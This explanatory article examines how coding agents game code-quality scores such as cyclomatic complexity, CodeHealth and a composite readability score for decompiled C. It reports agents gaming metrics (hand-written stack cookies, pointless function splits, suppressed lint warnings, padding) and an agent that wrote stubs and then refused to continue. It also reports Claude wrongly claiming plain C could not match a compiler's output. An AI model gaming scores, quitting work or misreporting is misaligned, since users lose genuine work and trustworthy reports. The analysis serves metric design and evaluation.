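# How coding agents game code-quality scores

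## What does a code-quality score measure, and when has an agent gamed it?

A code-quality score is a number that a program computes from source code in place of a property that is hard to measure directly, usually how easily someone can understand and change the code. Programmers have used such scores since the 1970s. Coding agents, which are language models that repeatedly read and edit files and run tools, now receive them too. An agent asked to raise a score often does, and sometimes the code improves as well. An agent games the score when it raises the number through an edit that leaves the code no better or makes it worse. Distinguishing gaming from improvement requires knowing exactly what the number measures.

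### One round of an agent's work

An agent works inside a harness, the program that passes text to the model and carries out the tool calls the model writes. The model writes calls to read a file, make an edit and run the tests. The harness adds the file's contents and the test output to the model's context, the text available to it when it produces its next step. The model then edits again or stops.

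Test results are often a coding agent's main feedback, and code can pass every test while becoming more complex. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) therefore adds a score. After each turn in which the agent changes code, a tool measures the changed functions and inserts a short report before the model's next call. In one run, which rebuilt a Python library from its specification, the report after the first turn listed a function called `attrib`, with a complexity of 18 against a limit of 6. The same message included advice to extract clearly named helper functions and a warning against arbitrary one-line wrappers and weakened tests. Two of the three authors work at Nera Software, and the measuring tool is their own.

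*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) describes an agent that has to request its score. The agent reads a file and calls a review tool, which returns a score from 1 to 10 and a list of code smells (patterns that often signal a design problem, such as a very long method). It rewrites the file, calls the tool again and repeats the process once more if smells remain. The agent never saw the tests that were later used to judge its work. Borg works at CodeScene, which sells the score.

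### The metrics

The numbers are easier to follow with some code to apply them to. This Python function computes a delivery charge:

```python
def shipping(order):
    if order.total <= 0:
        raise ValueError("empty order")
    if order.country == "UK" and order.total > 50:
        return 0
    fee = 5
    for item in order.items:
        if item.kind == "heavy":
            fee += 4
        elif item.kind == "fragile":
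            fee += 2
    return fee
```

**Cyclomatic complexity**, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. It equals the number of decision points plus one. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual of an open-source Python tool, counts each `if`, `elif`, `for`, `while`, `except`, `and` and `or` as one decision point and does not count `else`. The function above has six decision points (two checks at the top, the `and`, the loop and the two branches inside it), so its complexity is 7.

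The count does not reflect names, the length of straight-line code or how deeply decisions are nested. It also depends on the tool. Sonar, a company that sells code checkers, defines the metric as one plus the number of conditional branches, and defines a branch separately for each language. Radon adds a point for every `assert`, so adding one to a function as a sanity check makes the function's score worse.

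**Cognitive complexity** is Sonar's attempt to improve on cyclomatic complexity. Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* compares two small methods that both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. One is a `switch` that returns a word for a number, and the other sums prime numbers using a loop inside a loop, a condition inside that, and a jump back to the outer loop. Most people would find the prime-number method much harder to read. Cognitive complexity adds a point for each break in the top-to-bottom flow and a further point for each level of nesting around that break, but it counts a whole `switch` only once. The `switch` method therefore scores 1, while the prime-number method scores 7, with one point for the outer loop, two for the inner loop, three for the condition and one for the jump.

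This measure is probably closer to what a reader experiences, but it still counts only control flow, not names or data. Moving a nested block into its own function resets the nesting to zero, which lowers the total whether or not the new function makes sense by itself.

The **Maintainability Index** folds several measurements into one number. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister introduced it in 1992. Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, recounts how they arrived at it: engineers rated a number of Hewlett-Packard systems for maintainability from 1 to 100, the two researchers calculated 40 metrics for the same systems, and a regression picked the combination that fitted the ratings best. The version in Microsoft's *Code metrics* documentation runs from 0 to 100:

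$$MI = \max\left(0,\ \frac{100}{171}\,(171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,G - 16.2\ln L)\right)$$

Here $G$ is cyclomatic complexity, $L$ is lines of code and $V$ is the Halstead volume, $V = N\log_2\eta$, where $N$ counts operators and operands and $\eta$ counts the distinct ones. Suppose the shipping function has a volume of 200. With $G = 7$ and $L = 12$, the index is about 59, far above 20, where Microsoft's green band begins.

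With everything else held fixed, halving the line count, say by packing statements together, raises the index by 6.6 points, while removing all six decisions raises it by 0.8. Van Deursen argues more generally that every ingredient of the index tracks size, so one might as well count lines. He adds that averages over a file hide its worst parts, and that toolmakers kept the coefficients from a small sample of C and Pascal programs without recalibrating them. The documentation for Radon, a tool that computes the index, describes it as very experimental.

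**Linter warnings** come from a program that checks source text against a list of rules without running the code. The score may be a count of warnings or a share of lines. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code, defines verbosity as the share of lines that either break one of 137 rules against wasteful code or duplicate other code. If the rules flagged three of the twelve lines above, verbosity would be 0.25. Adding three lines that no rule flags would lower it to 0.20, even if the program didn't need them.

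A linter finds only the problems its rules cover. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the Python linter Pylint, the Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity to compare code from language models. They treated all three as relative signals, on the grounds that no single metric fully matches a professional developer's judgement of maintainability.

**Test coverage** is the share of lines that run when the tests run:

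$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{lines executed by the tests}}{\text{executable lines}}$$

A single test with a £60 order from the UK executes four of the twelve lines in `shipping`, so coverage is 33%. Adding tests for an empty order and for a £30 order with one heavy item and one fragile item raises coverage to 100%. It would still be 100% if the tests called the function and never checked the answer. The tests also never try an item that is neither heavy nor fragile, and full coverage doesn't reveal that gap. Chapados and colleagues gave their agents a narrower form of the metric, the number of changed lines that no test executes, with a target of zero.

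**CodeHealth** is CodeScene's score for code quality, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). *Code Red* (2022) describes it as proprietary, but *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that CodeScene detects 25 smells in Python and combines their number and severity into a score for each file. A single smell can depend on several measurements. To detect a "Brain Method", a function that does too much, the tool looks at the function's length, cyclomatic complexity, nesting and how central it is. Files that score 9 or above count as healthy, and files below 4 count as unhealthy.

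CodeScene's *Code Health* documentation recommends scoring a whole codebase by averaging its files' scores, weighted by lines. In its example, one file of 5,000 lines scores 2, and two files of 100 and 10 lines score 10 each. The plain average is 7.3, but the weighted average is about 2.2, which is a much fairer description because nearly all the code is in the bad file.

CodeHealth does not depend on whether the code works. Hagatulah and colleagues report a single rate for files whose score went up, including files that no longer compile. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) also point out in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* that the tool scores whole files rather than ranges of lines, so the score after a small change to a large old file mostly reflects the old code.

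The **erosion index** was built for code that agents write, or at least for a habit Orlanski and colleagues saw in it: agents tend to patch new logic into functions that are already complicated. They give each function $f$ a mass, its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its line count, and then take the share of total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10} CC(f)\sqrt{\mathrm{SLOC}(f)}}{\sum_{f} CC(f)\sqrt{\mathrm{SLOC}(f)}}$$

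Suppose a program has three functions. The first has complexity 16 and 25 lines, for a mass of 80. The second has complexity 4 and 16 lines, for a mass of 16, and the third has complexity 2 and 4 lines, for a mass of 4. Only the first has complexity above 10, so the index is 80/100, or 0.80. If someone splits that function into two, with complexities of 8 and 9, the index drops to zero, even though all fifteen decisions remain. Chapados and colleagues, who used an adapted version of the index, say that splitting functions can lower it without simplifying control flow.

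### Weighted sums and gates

Each of these numbers leaves out something another one includes, so the natural move is to combine them. A composite metric is one score computed from several metrics, most often as a weighted sum:

$$S = w_1m_1 + w_2m_2 + \dots + w_nm_n$$

The Maintainability Index is a weighted sum that includes logarithms. CodeHealth also uses weights, which users can change for each rule.

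In a weighted sum, a gain in one term can offset a loss in another. Suppose a score is 60% structure and 40% the share of tests that pass, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If an edit raises structure from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers the share of passing tests from 1 to 0.6, the score rises from 0.70 to 0.78, even though nobody would accept that edit.

A gate, which is a condition that must hold before the score counts, prevents this trade. Hagatulah and colleagues use one in their main measure of success. They count a refactoring (a change to the structure of code that keeps its behaviour) as effective only if the file compiles, passes its tests and ends with a higher CodeHealth score than before. Under such a rule, the edit that broke four tests in ten would not count as effective. But a gate catches only the failures its checks cover. An edit can pass all three tests of the shipping function and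 still fail on the ordinary item that none of them includes.

Orlanski and colleagues report erosion, which measures how concentrated the code's complexity is, separately from verbosity because either can increase without much change in the other.

### A test for gaming

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

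People who design code metrics know this. Campbell writes that Sonar chose its rules for cognitive complexity expecting programmers to try to improve whatever it measured. But the law is about measures in general, and judging a particular edit requires a more specific test. An agent has gamed a score if the score improved, the quality it is meant to measure did not, and the edit worked only because the score is an imperfect measure of that quality. A reviewer can check the last condition by finding the part of the edit that improved the score and asking whether that part also improved the code.

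Suppose an agent has to bring `shipping`, at complexity 7, under the limit of 6 that Chapados and colleagues used.

The agent moves the loop into a new function, `handling_fee(items)`. Programmers call this refactoring Extract Method. Each of the two functions now has a complexity of 4. A reader can learn the free-delivery rule without reading the surcharge code, and a test can check the surcharges alone. This isn't gaming, because the code improved along with the score.

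In a *pointless split*, the agent cuts the function after its first check and moves everything else into `shipping_part_two(order)`. The two functions have complexities of 2 and 6, both within the limit. A reader who wants to know what delivery costs must now open both functions to follow the same logic as before. This is gaming, because the split meets the limit only by dividing the complexity between two functions, which helps nobody. The complexity figures aren't enough to tell it apart from the useful extraction, since both versions meet the limit and in both the two functions add up to 8.

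Suppose the agent makes an honest mistake. It replaces the two branches in the loop with a lookup table of surcharges, which is a reasonable idea and lowers the complexity to 5. But it writes `SURCHARGE[item.kind]` and forgets the default of zero, so the function crashes on every ordinary item. The code is now worse, despite its better score. The bug didn't improve the score, since the correct line, `SURCHARGE.get(item.kind, 0)`, would also have scored 5, so this is a defect and not gaming. The remedy is a better test that includes an ordinary item.

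*A silenced warning.* Another target might be zero linter warnings. Suppose the linter flags a function for catching every possible exception, which hides real errors. The agent adds a comment that makes the linter skip the line, so the count falls by one while the errors stay hidden. This is clearly gaming if the warning was right, but if it was a false alarm, the comment makes the score more accurate. In CodeHealth, a user can disable an entire rule by setting its weight to zero in a file inside the repository, and so can an agent that can edit any file there. CodeScene cautions that the reported score can then look better than the earlier baseline.

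The test does not consider what the agent intended, partly because intent has to be inferred, whereas the edit and the scores can be inspected. An agent's own explanation of an edit is only more output from the same model. The better reason is that the harm is the same whatever the agent intended. Suppose that the agent, while tidying the loop, drops the `elif` branch for fragile items. Complexity falls to 6 and the function meets its limit. The score improved because the surcharge is missing, so the test counts the edit as gaming, whether the model meant to drop the branch or lost track of it. The shop undercharges by the same amount either way, and a score that rewards lost behaviour will keep rewarding it until someone adds a gate. The narrower term reward hacking, which means gaming the signal that trains or grades a model (including interfering with the grader), also implies nothing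 about intent here.

Because the test leaves out intent, it depends entirely on judging quality independently of the score, and people disagree about quality. It is easy to decide whether `handling_fee` should be its own function. But two experienced programmers may well disagree about whether splitting a 40-line function into five improved the code, and the test can't settle such a case until somebody finds another way to measure whether the split helped.

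## What did agents do when told to maximise one structural score?

The most direct account of agents trying to maximise a single structural score comes from decompilation, which turns a compiled program back into source code. In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, Archibald and Thijssen (2026) describe three attempts to have agents make decompiled C code easier to read. The agent had tools but no score in Phase 1, one structural score in Phase 2, and a composite score that the researchers designed in Phase 3.

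### What a decompiler produces

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and throws away whatever the processor doesn't need, including comments, most names and the layout of data structures. A decompiler works backwards from the instructions. Here is the surcharge loop from the shipping example, written in C:

```c
int handling_fee(Item *items, int n) {
    int fee = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
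        if (items[i].kind == HEAVY)
            fee += 4;
        else if (items[i].kind == FRAGILE)
            fee += 2;
    }
    return fee;
}
```

Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, might turn the compiled version into something like this:

```c
int FUN_00101149(long param_1, int param_2) {
    int local_10 = 0;
    for (int local_c = 0; local_c < param_2; local_c = local_c + 1) {
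        if (*(int *)(param_1 + (long)local_c * 16) == 1)
            local_10 = local_10 + 4;
        else if (*(int *)(param_1 + (long)local_c * 16) == 2)
            local_10 = local_10 + 2;
    }
    return local_10;
}
```

Both functions do the same thing, but a reader of the second has to work out that `param_1` is a list of items, that each item is 16 bytes and that 1 means heavy. Real output is often worse. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) describes placeholder types, raw memory offsets and control flow full of `goto` statements, and notes that such code often won't compile.

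People who study malware or security holes read a lot of this code, usually without the original source. A language model can guess that the loop adds up surcharges and choose better names. The analyst then needs a way to tell whether the new version still does what the program does and is easier to read.

### Phase 1: tools and no score

Archibald and Thijssen first connected an agent directly to Ghidra. The agent could decompile functions, rename them, correct their types and save the changes, and it chose what to work on. It put real effort into the first few functions, then started writing stubs, which are empty stand-ins for a function's body. In programs with hundreds of functions, it properly analysed only 10 to 15% of them. It also misremembered the parameters of functions it had already improved when it came across calls to them, and it eventually refused to continue.

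The two researchers blame the lack of a measurable goal, which is plausible. But before the next attempt, they also replaced the long session with a series of short runs, each of which asked a new agent for one small improvement. They found that short runs produced better code than long ones, so some of the later progress may have come from the shorter runs and not from the score.

### Phase 2: similarity as the only goal

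The Phase 2 score compared the control-flow graph of the agent's compiled C code with that of the original program. A control-flow graph maps a function as boxes and arrows. Each box is a block of instructions that always run together, and each arrow is a possible jump from one block to another. The graph of the surcharge loop has a box for the loop's test, one for each comparison and one for each addition, with an arrow leading back to the start. If the two programs' graphs are much the same, the agent's code has probably kept the original logic.

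clearbluejar, in *ghidriff ghidra binary diffing engine*, explains the appeal of this kind of comparison in connection with another tool: it ignores changes in instruction order and in which registers the compiler picked. Archibald and Thijssen used radare2, an open-source toolkit, to score each function from 0 to 1. When radare2 couldn't compare the graphs, their program fell back on a weighted sum of size (50%), number of blocks (30%) and instructions (20%). They had also looked at methods that come closer to comparing behaviour, such as symbolic execution, which reasons about many possible inputs at once, and decided that the extra cost and complexity weren't worth it.

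In each round, an automated loop compiled the current C code and compared it with the original program. The agent received the scores and a list of the functions that matched worst, then rewrote the code. The loop compiled the new version and kept it only if the similarity had gone up. This continued until the score passed a threshold.

Similarity rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95 within a few rounds, but the two researchers who read the code found it had become harder to understand. Partly readable functions were drifting back towards the decompiler's style. In their example, a function that sums an array at first calls its total `result` and its index `i`. Afterwards both are called `rax`, the name of a processor register, and pointer arithmetic has replaced the array access. They also describe agents keeping names such as `local_8`, using untyped pointers, preserving odd control flow and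 writing stack cookies by hand.

Changing little was the easiest way to score well. The decompiler derives its output from the jumps in the machine code, so code that stays close to that output tends to compile back to a similar graph. Turning a tangle of jumps into a clean loop might add or remove a block, which lowers the score. Renaming `local_10` to `fee` doesn't affect the score because the compiler discards names. Under the rule for keeping versions, the program would also have thrown away a version that only improved the names, because the similarity would have been unchanged.

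"Little" here is relative to the decompiler's output. Code that somebody had already cleaned up had to change quite a lot to return to something close to it.

The stack cookies are the clearest case of gaming. A stack cookie is a value that a compiler can add to a function to catch memory overflows, and checking it adds a branch to the graph. If the recompiled version lacks that branch, writing the check by hand restores it and raises the similarity, but leaves the reader with several lines that no programmer would normally write. The register names are harder to classify. Renaming `result` to `rax` was probably neglect, because it can't have raised the score and the score didn't penalise poor names.

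We don't know how often any of this happened. Archibald and Thijssen say that readability suffered in many cases, but they don't report how many programs they tried in Phase 2, how many functions got worse or how readability was judged. The only evidence is one illustrated example, which may be a sketch, because the function would return zero for any array. Its total and loop counter have the same name, so the inner variable hides the outer one.

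Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games have seen much the same thing. They practise matching decompilation, which means writing C code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original game. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis describes giving an agent a match percentage after every build. Lewis also warns that a perfect match isn't enough, because C code that pasted in the original assembly instructions could achieve one.

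The agents didn't go that far, but Lewis found in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that successful matches were often full of pointer arithmetic, `goto` statements and awkward temporary variables. This later made it harder to match more functions. Lewis explains in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that the agent worked best when it could copy from a similar finished function, and the ugly matches made poor examples. Lewis had Claude clean them up in separate runs, one function at a time, and it did this reasonably well, so it could write more readable code when that was the task.

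GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes a Game Boy Advance project in which Claude relied too heavily on register pins, annotations that force a variable into a particular register. Claude claimed that ordinary C couldn't reproduce the compiler's choices, but people with more decompilation experience quickly dismissed this. Like Lewis's posts, this is one person's account of one project and gives no count of how often it happened, but it makes the Phase 2 story easier to believe.

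A program is more likely to keep working if its rewritten code stays close to the decompiler's output. Liu and colleagues tested this on 291 functions from public C libraries by running the original and the decompiled code on the same automatically generated inputs. LLM4Decompile, a language model trained to rewrite Ghidra's output, raised the share of functions that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that matched the original on every input fell from 74% to 62%. DeGPT-Qwen, which makes light edits and removed only 16% of the decompiler's placeholders across the whole study, compiled 74% of the functions and matched 69%. These systems weren't agents working towards a score, but the results suggest that cautious editing helps preserve behaviour while leaving code hard to read.

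### Phase 3: the Quantitative Readability Score

Archibald and Thijssen concluded that one metric wasn't enough. Their replacement, the Quantitative Readability Score (QRS), multiplies a composite readability score $C$ by a gate $BS$:

$$QRS = BS \times C, \qquad C = 0.34\,LS + 0.33\,SS + 0.33\,IQ$$

$$BS = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if structural similarity} \ge 0.85 \\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

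**Lexical Surprisal** ($LS$) measures how predictable code is to a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so unexpected tokens have high surprisal. The tool strips out comments, averages the surprisal over a function's tokens ($s_{avg}$) and calculates $LS = 1 - s_{avg}/10$, so more predictable code scores higher.

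**Structural Simplicity** ($SS$) combines cyclomatic complexity ($cc$), nesting depth ($nd$) and length in lines ($fl$):

$$SS = 1 - \left(0.5\min\!\left(\tfrac{cc}{20},1\right) + 0.3\min\!\left(\tfrac{nd}{8},1\right) + 0.2\min\!\left(\tfrac{fl}{200},1\right)\right)$$

**Idiomatic Quality** ($IQ$) is one minus the number of linter violations per line of code. The linter, clang-tidy, checks for ten patterns, including decompiler-style names, `goto` statements, unexplained numbers and pointer arithmetic.

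The decompiled surcharge function above has a complexity of 4, a nesting depth of 2 and 10 lines, so its Structural Simplicity is 0.815. The original has the same structure and score. If the decompiled version had an average surprisal of 3.2 and seven linter violations, its Lexical Surprisal score would be 0.68, its Idiomatic Quality 0.30 and its composite 0.60. If the original had an average surprisal of 1.5 and no violations, its composite would be 0.89. Almost all of the improvement a reader would notice comes from the names and the array access.

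The designers tried to make the score hard to game by penalising specific faults instead of rewarding preferred patterns. They assumed that models would eventually learn how each part worked. They argue that Lexical Surprisal resists gaming because code that a language model can easily predict is also easier for people to read.

The evidence for that link is mixed. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people answered questions more slowly and less accurately when code had higher perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the code. But *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) found that perplexity averaged over a whole snippet did not reliably predict how well people understood it. A rare number or separator can raise perplexity without making the code harder to read, and predictable code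 can contain a subtle dependency that is easy to miss. For decompiled Java, *Demystifying and Assessing Code Understandability in Java Decompilation* (2024) found that neither cognitive complexity nor perplexity from a simpler kind of language model was an entirely suitable measure of understandability.

They also argue that Structural Simplicity is hard to game because reducing complexity takes real refactoring, but the pointless split of `shipping` took none. In this setting, the gate would probably catch some such splits, because radare2 compares the program function by function.

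### Two experiments on 210 programs

The test set contained 210 small, synthetic compiled programs, but only 12 were unique. They implemented textbook routines such as bubble sort, binary search and linked lists, which a language model has probably seen many times. An agent built with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK worked on each program in short rounds. In each round, it received its scores, advice on the weakest part and an instruction to make small improvements while preserving the program's function. The target was to reach a QRS of at least 0.75 and meet a threshold for structural similarity.

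In the first experiment the agent couldn't run commands. In the second it could, so it was able to compile its code and read the error messages.

| | No commands | With commands |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in total | 1,453 | 826 |
| Programs that missed the target | 53 | 18 |
| Average gain in QRS | 0.420 | 0.509 |
| Average gain in structural similarity | 0.484 | 0.582 |

Archibald and Thijssen's results establish neither part of their conclusion, which is that an agent can turn decompiled C into readable source code and that it can do so without changing what the program does.

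The gate is the main problem on the readability side. For the surcharge function, with its composite fixed at 0.60, QRS is 0.06 while the gate is closed and 0.60 once the code compiles and its graph is similar enough. That gain of 0.54 is larger than the average gain in either experiment, and it requires no better names. Restoring the original source would add only another 0.29. Sometimes making decompiled code compile takes only a few missing type definitions. In one analysis, Liu and colleagues added a block of such definitions to decompiler output and left every function body unchanged.

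This matters because none of the code in the experiments compiled at the start. Archibald and Thijssen say that the QRS is meant for code that already compiles and matches, and that the scores are meaningless before then. They set the gate's lower value at 0.1 instead of zero so that agents would get some reward for readability in code that didn't compile. But at that value, even perfectly readable code can score only 0.1.

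Running commands also seems to have helped mostly by getting more programs through the gate, which requires them to compile and pass the similarity check. The average QRS gain was 0.089 larger in the experiment where agents could run commands. The gain in Idiomatic Quality was 0.052 larger, which adds only about 0.017 to the final score, and the other two readability measures hardly changed.

Idiomatic Quality was still one of the main contributors to the overall gains, so agents did remove patterns that the linter flags. Some of that was probably real improvement. `items` is a better name than `param_1` if the variable really holds a list of items. But a linter can check only the form of a name, not whether it is accurate, and with a placeholder the reader can at least see that the meaning is still unknown. When Liu and colleagues tested functions from public libraries, compiled code behaved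 differently from the original 53% of the time if a model had introduced a new field, type or function call, and 20% of the time if it had not. They caution that harder functions might explain part of the gap.

Some of the reported figures don't agree with each other:

- The researchers give the number of programs that failed to reach a similarity of 0.5 in the first experiment as 21, or 23.33%. But 21 out of 210 is 10%, and 23.33% would be 49.
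- They report the average benefit of command access as 0.089 in one place and 0.26 in another.
- Failures fell from 53 to 18, which is an improvement of 35, but they give it as 34.
- Their guide to the scores describes code between 0.35 and 0.55 as most likely failing to compile, although the formula can't give such code more than 0.10.

The reported averages of 5.92 and 2.93 rounds per program also look wrong, because the totals give 6.92 and 3.93. Both are exactly one too low, so the researchers may have left out the first round.

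The average gains are harder to explain because they seem lower than the formula allows. In the first experiment, 157 of the 210 programs reached at least 0.75. If every program started at 0.10 or below, as the formula requires for code that doesn't compile, the average gain must have been at least 0.46, but the reported figure is 0.420. The same calculation for the second experiment gives a minimum of 0.58, but the reported figure is 0.509. Either the experiments used a different version of the score or some of the numbers are wrong.

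Nobody reports running the programs to check whether they still worked. If an agent changed `i < n` to `i <= n` in the surcharge function, the loop would read past the end of the list, but the control-flow graph would look the same. Swapping the two surcharges wouldn't change the graph either. Archibald and Thijssen acknowledge that high structural similarity doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. They also say that it reliably detects the mistakes agents typically make, but they report no test of this claim.

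Liu and colleagues also tested 287 functions with known vulnerabilities. For 25 of them, LLM4Decompile's version compiled but no longer crashed on the input that should have triggered the bug. A security analyst reading the cleaned-up code could therefore miss the vulnerability.

No human rated the code in either experiment. The QRS was both the agent's guide to what to improve and the measure of whether it had succeeded. Archibald and Thijssen admit that this is circular and describe the score as a proxy that still needs checking against human judgement. Other measures were available. The survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) describes a readability index for decompiled code that correlates with people's ratings. Scherf, Fischer and Zabel propose asking questions about the code and scoring the answers. Studies with people are expensive but possible. For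 *Decompiling the Synergy*, researchers observed 48 people over 109 hours of reverse engineering.

### When every step had to raise the score

Archibald and Thijssen also tried accepting a new version only when it raised the QRS. This didn't improve the results, and the process appeared to get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the score even though a better version exists. When they read the code, they found that a drop lasting one or two rounds could lead to a larger gain later.

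Suppose an agent replaces the raw offsets in the surcharge function with an `Item` type but forgets to update another function that uses the same data. The program no longer compiles, so the gate cuts its score from 0.60 to about 0.06. One more round would fix the other function and leave the code better than before, but a rule that accepts only improvements would discard the new type first.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the main results, because the two researchers also report that no round in either experiment lowered the QRS. A rule that rejected lower scores would have had nothing to reject in those experiments. They may have tried the rule in separate runs, but they give no figures for it.

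Lewis ran into a similar problem with a permuter, a program that makes small random changes to code and looks for a higher match percentage. It could delete a function call that the original game needed, because the deletion made the rest of the code line up better. Claude then started working around these changes as if they were clues, and Lewis eventually removed the tool.

Phase 2 scored code only on similarity and kept only the versions that raised the score. Archibald and Thijssen changed both the score and the rule for accepting edits in Phase 3. They attribute the unreadable code in Phase 2 to the single metric, which was probably a large part of the cause, since similarity gave agents no reason to choose good names. But they never ran the similarity score with a looser rule, so they can't say how much the metric and the rule each contributed.

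## Why can a combined score still be gamed?

Archibald and Thijssen expected their Quantitative Readability Score to resist gaming because it combines three measures. They argue that with nearly equal weights, an agent must improve at least two of them to reach the target of 0.75. They didn't test this, and under their formula improving one measure is sometimes enough. The decompiled surcharge function, for example, had a composite of 0.60. Five of its names are placeholders (`FUN_00101149`, `param_1`, `param_2`, `local_10` and `local_c`). If those names account for five of its seven warnings, renaming them, even inaccurately, raises the linter measure from 0.30 to 0.80 and the composite to 0.76 with the other two measures unchanged.

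This calculation and the ones that follow apply the published formula to invented edits. Archibald and Thijssen don't report seeing an agent make them.

### Compensation, dilution and saturation

The simplest weakness of a weighted sum is that a high value on one measure can make up for a low value on another. If Lexical Surprisal and Structural Simplicity are both 0.90, they contribute 0.603 to the total. To reach 0.75, Idiomatic Quality then has to contribute only 0.147, which requires a value of about 0.45. A 100-line function can have that value with 55 linter warnings. Even with perfect values on the other two measures, Idiomatic Quality must be at least 0.24 for the total to reach 0.75.

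An average hides differences between the scores it combines. A decompiler may recover a program's structure well but its data types badly, so *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for decompilers, gives five separate readability scores as well as their mean.

Dilution works on any measure that divides by size, such as Idiomatic Quality, which depends on warnings per line. Suppose an agent pads a 50-line function that has 10 warnings with 50 clean but useless lines. Idiomatic Quality rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Structural Simplicity falls by 0.05, because it includes a penalty for length. With everything else unchanged, the composite still goes up:

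$$\Delta C = 0.33\,(0.10 - 0.05) \approx +0.017$$

That gain is small, but it can matter near the threshold. One of Archibald and Thijssen's examples, a function called `compute_hash`, scores 0.74. If it were 100 lines long with 29 warnings, 35 lines of padding would raise its score to 0.751. The similarity gate might not stop this, because an optimising compiler removes statements that have no effect. Lexical Surprisal might also rise, because it averages over tokens, and repetitive lines are easy to predict.

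A measure saturates when it stops responding to changes in the code. Structural Simplicity treats every complexity above 20 as 20. An agent therefore gains nothing by cutting a function's complexity from 40 to 21, although that would probably help a reader more than going from 6 to 5, which adds 0.008 to the composite. It also loses nothing by adding thirty decisions to a function that already has a complexity of 20. The length penalty stops growing at 200 lines, so padding a function beyond that adds no further penalty. Doubling a 200-line function with 60 warnings to 400 lines even raises the composite by about 0.05.

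The gate also has a flat region, where a similarity of 0.86 counts as much as 0.99. An agent can therefore give up some similarity without lowering its score, even if the lost part mattered to the program.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These are faults in one formula, and a designer could fix some of them. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four general ways that optimizing a measure breaks its connection with the goal. They define each one for a single measure and note in a footnote that multiple measures behave similarly. A weighted sum is a single measure, so the definitions apply to it directly.

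**Regressional Goodhart** comes from ordinary error in the score. If a score $M$ equals true quality $G$ plus error, choosing the highest $M$ favors versions whose error happened to raise their score. An agent might write twenty versions of `shipping` and keep the one with the best score. If quality and error vary by the same amount and both follow a normal distribution, a version that scores 10 points above average has a true quality only about 5 points above average, on average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this.

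In that example, the chosen version is still better than average, so the error wastes some effort but does no damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether such errors do damage depends on how often very large ones occur. When the errors have a long tail, optimising the measure can harm the goal. A code score might have such a tail if its errors are usually small but an edit that deletes a payment check occasionally gets full marks.

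**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range where it worked. In code that people write, short functions are usually easier to follow than long ones. But an agent that keeps shortening functions could produce 200 one-line functions, and a reader would have to open dozens of them to follow one calculation. The Maintainability Index is vulnerable to this because its formula came from ratings of existing systems, not of code that an agent had rewritten to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the problem to extrapolating beyond one's data and considers it harder to anticipate than regressional error because the behaviour changes sharply.

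**Causal Goodhart** occurs when a measure correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, so raising the measure doesn't improve quality. Careful programmers tend to document their functions, so documentation and good code often occur together. An agent that writes "Handles the fee" above `handling_fee` adds documentation without that care. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from chatbots. Longer answers may be better because they are more informative, but selecting for length can produce answers that are longer without being more informative.

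In **adversarial Goodhart**, a second party has a different goal from whoever chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Similarly, an agent that earns a point for each linter warning it fixes could earn points by writing code full of warnings in one step and fixing them in the next.

### What extra metrics do prevent

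The case for combined scores is stronger than these examples suggest, because an edit has to raise one measure without lowering the others by as much, which rules out some easy tricks. Archibald and Thijssen's score would have penalised much of what their agents did when similarity was the only goal. A handwritten stack cookie lowers Structural Simplicity, and pointer arithmetic and decompiler-style names lower Idiomatic Quality.

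Averaging several metrics can also reduce the effect of luck. In the example of the twenty versions, half of the winner's lead was luck. If the score were the average of three metrics with separate errors of the same size, the errors would partly cancel, and a version that scored 10 points above average would actually be about 7.5 points better. More such metrics would bring that figure closer to 10.

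Averaging doesn't reduce an error that every metric shares, though. Archibald and Thijssen list independence among their design principles, but they mean that the program calculates each measure on its own. One edit can still change several measures at once, as renaming does with surprisal and linter warnings. None of the three metrics detects whether a name is accurate, so they share that error.

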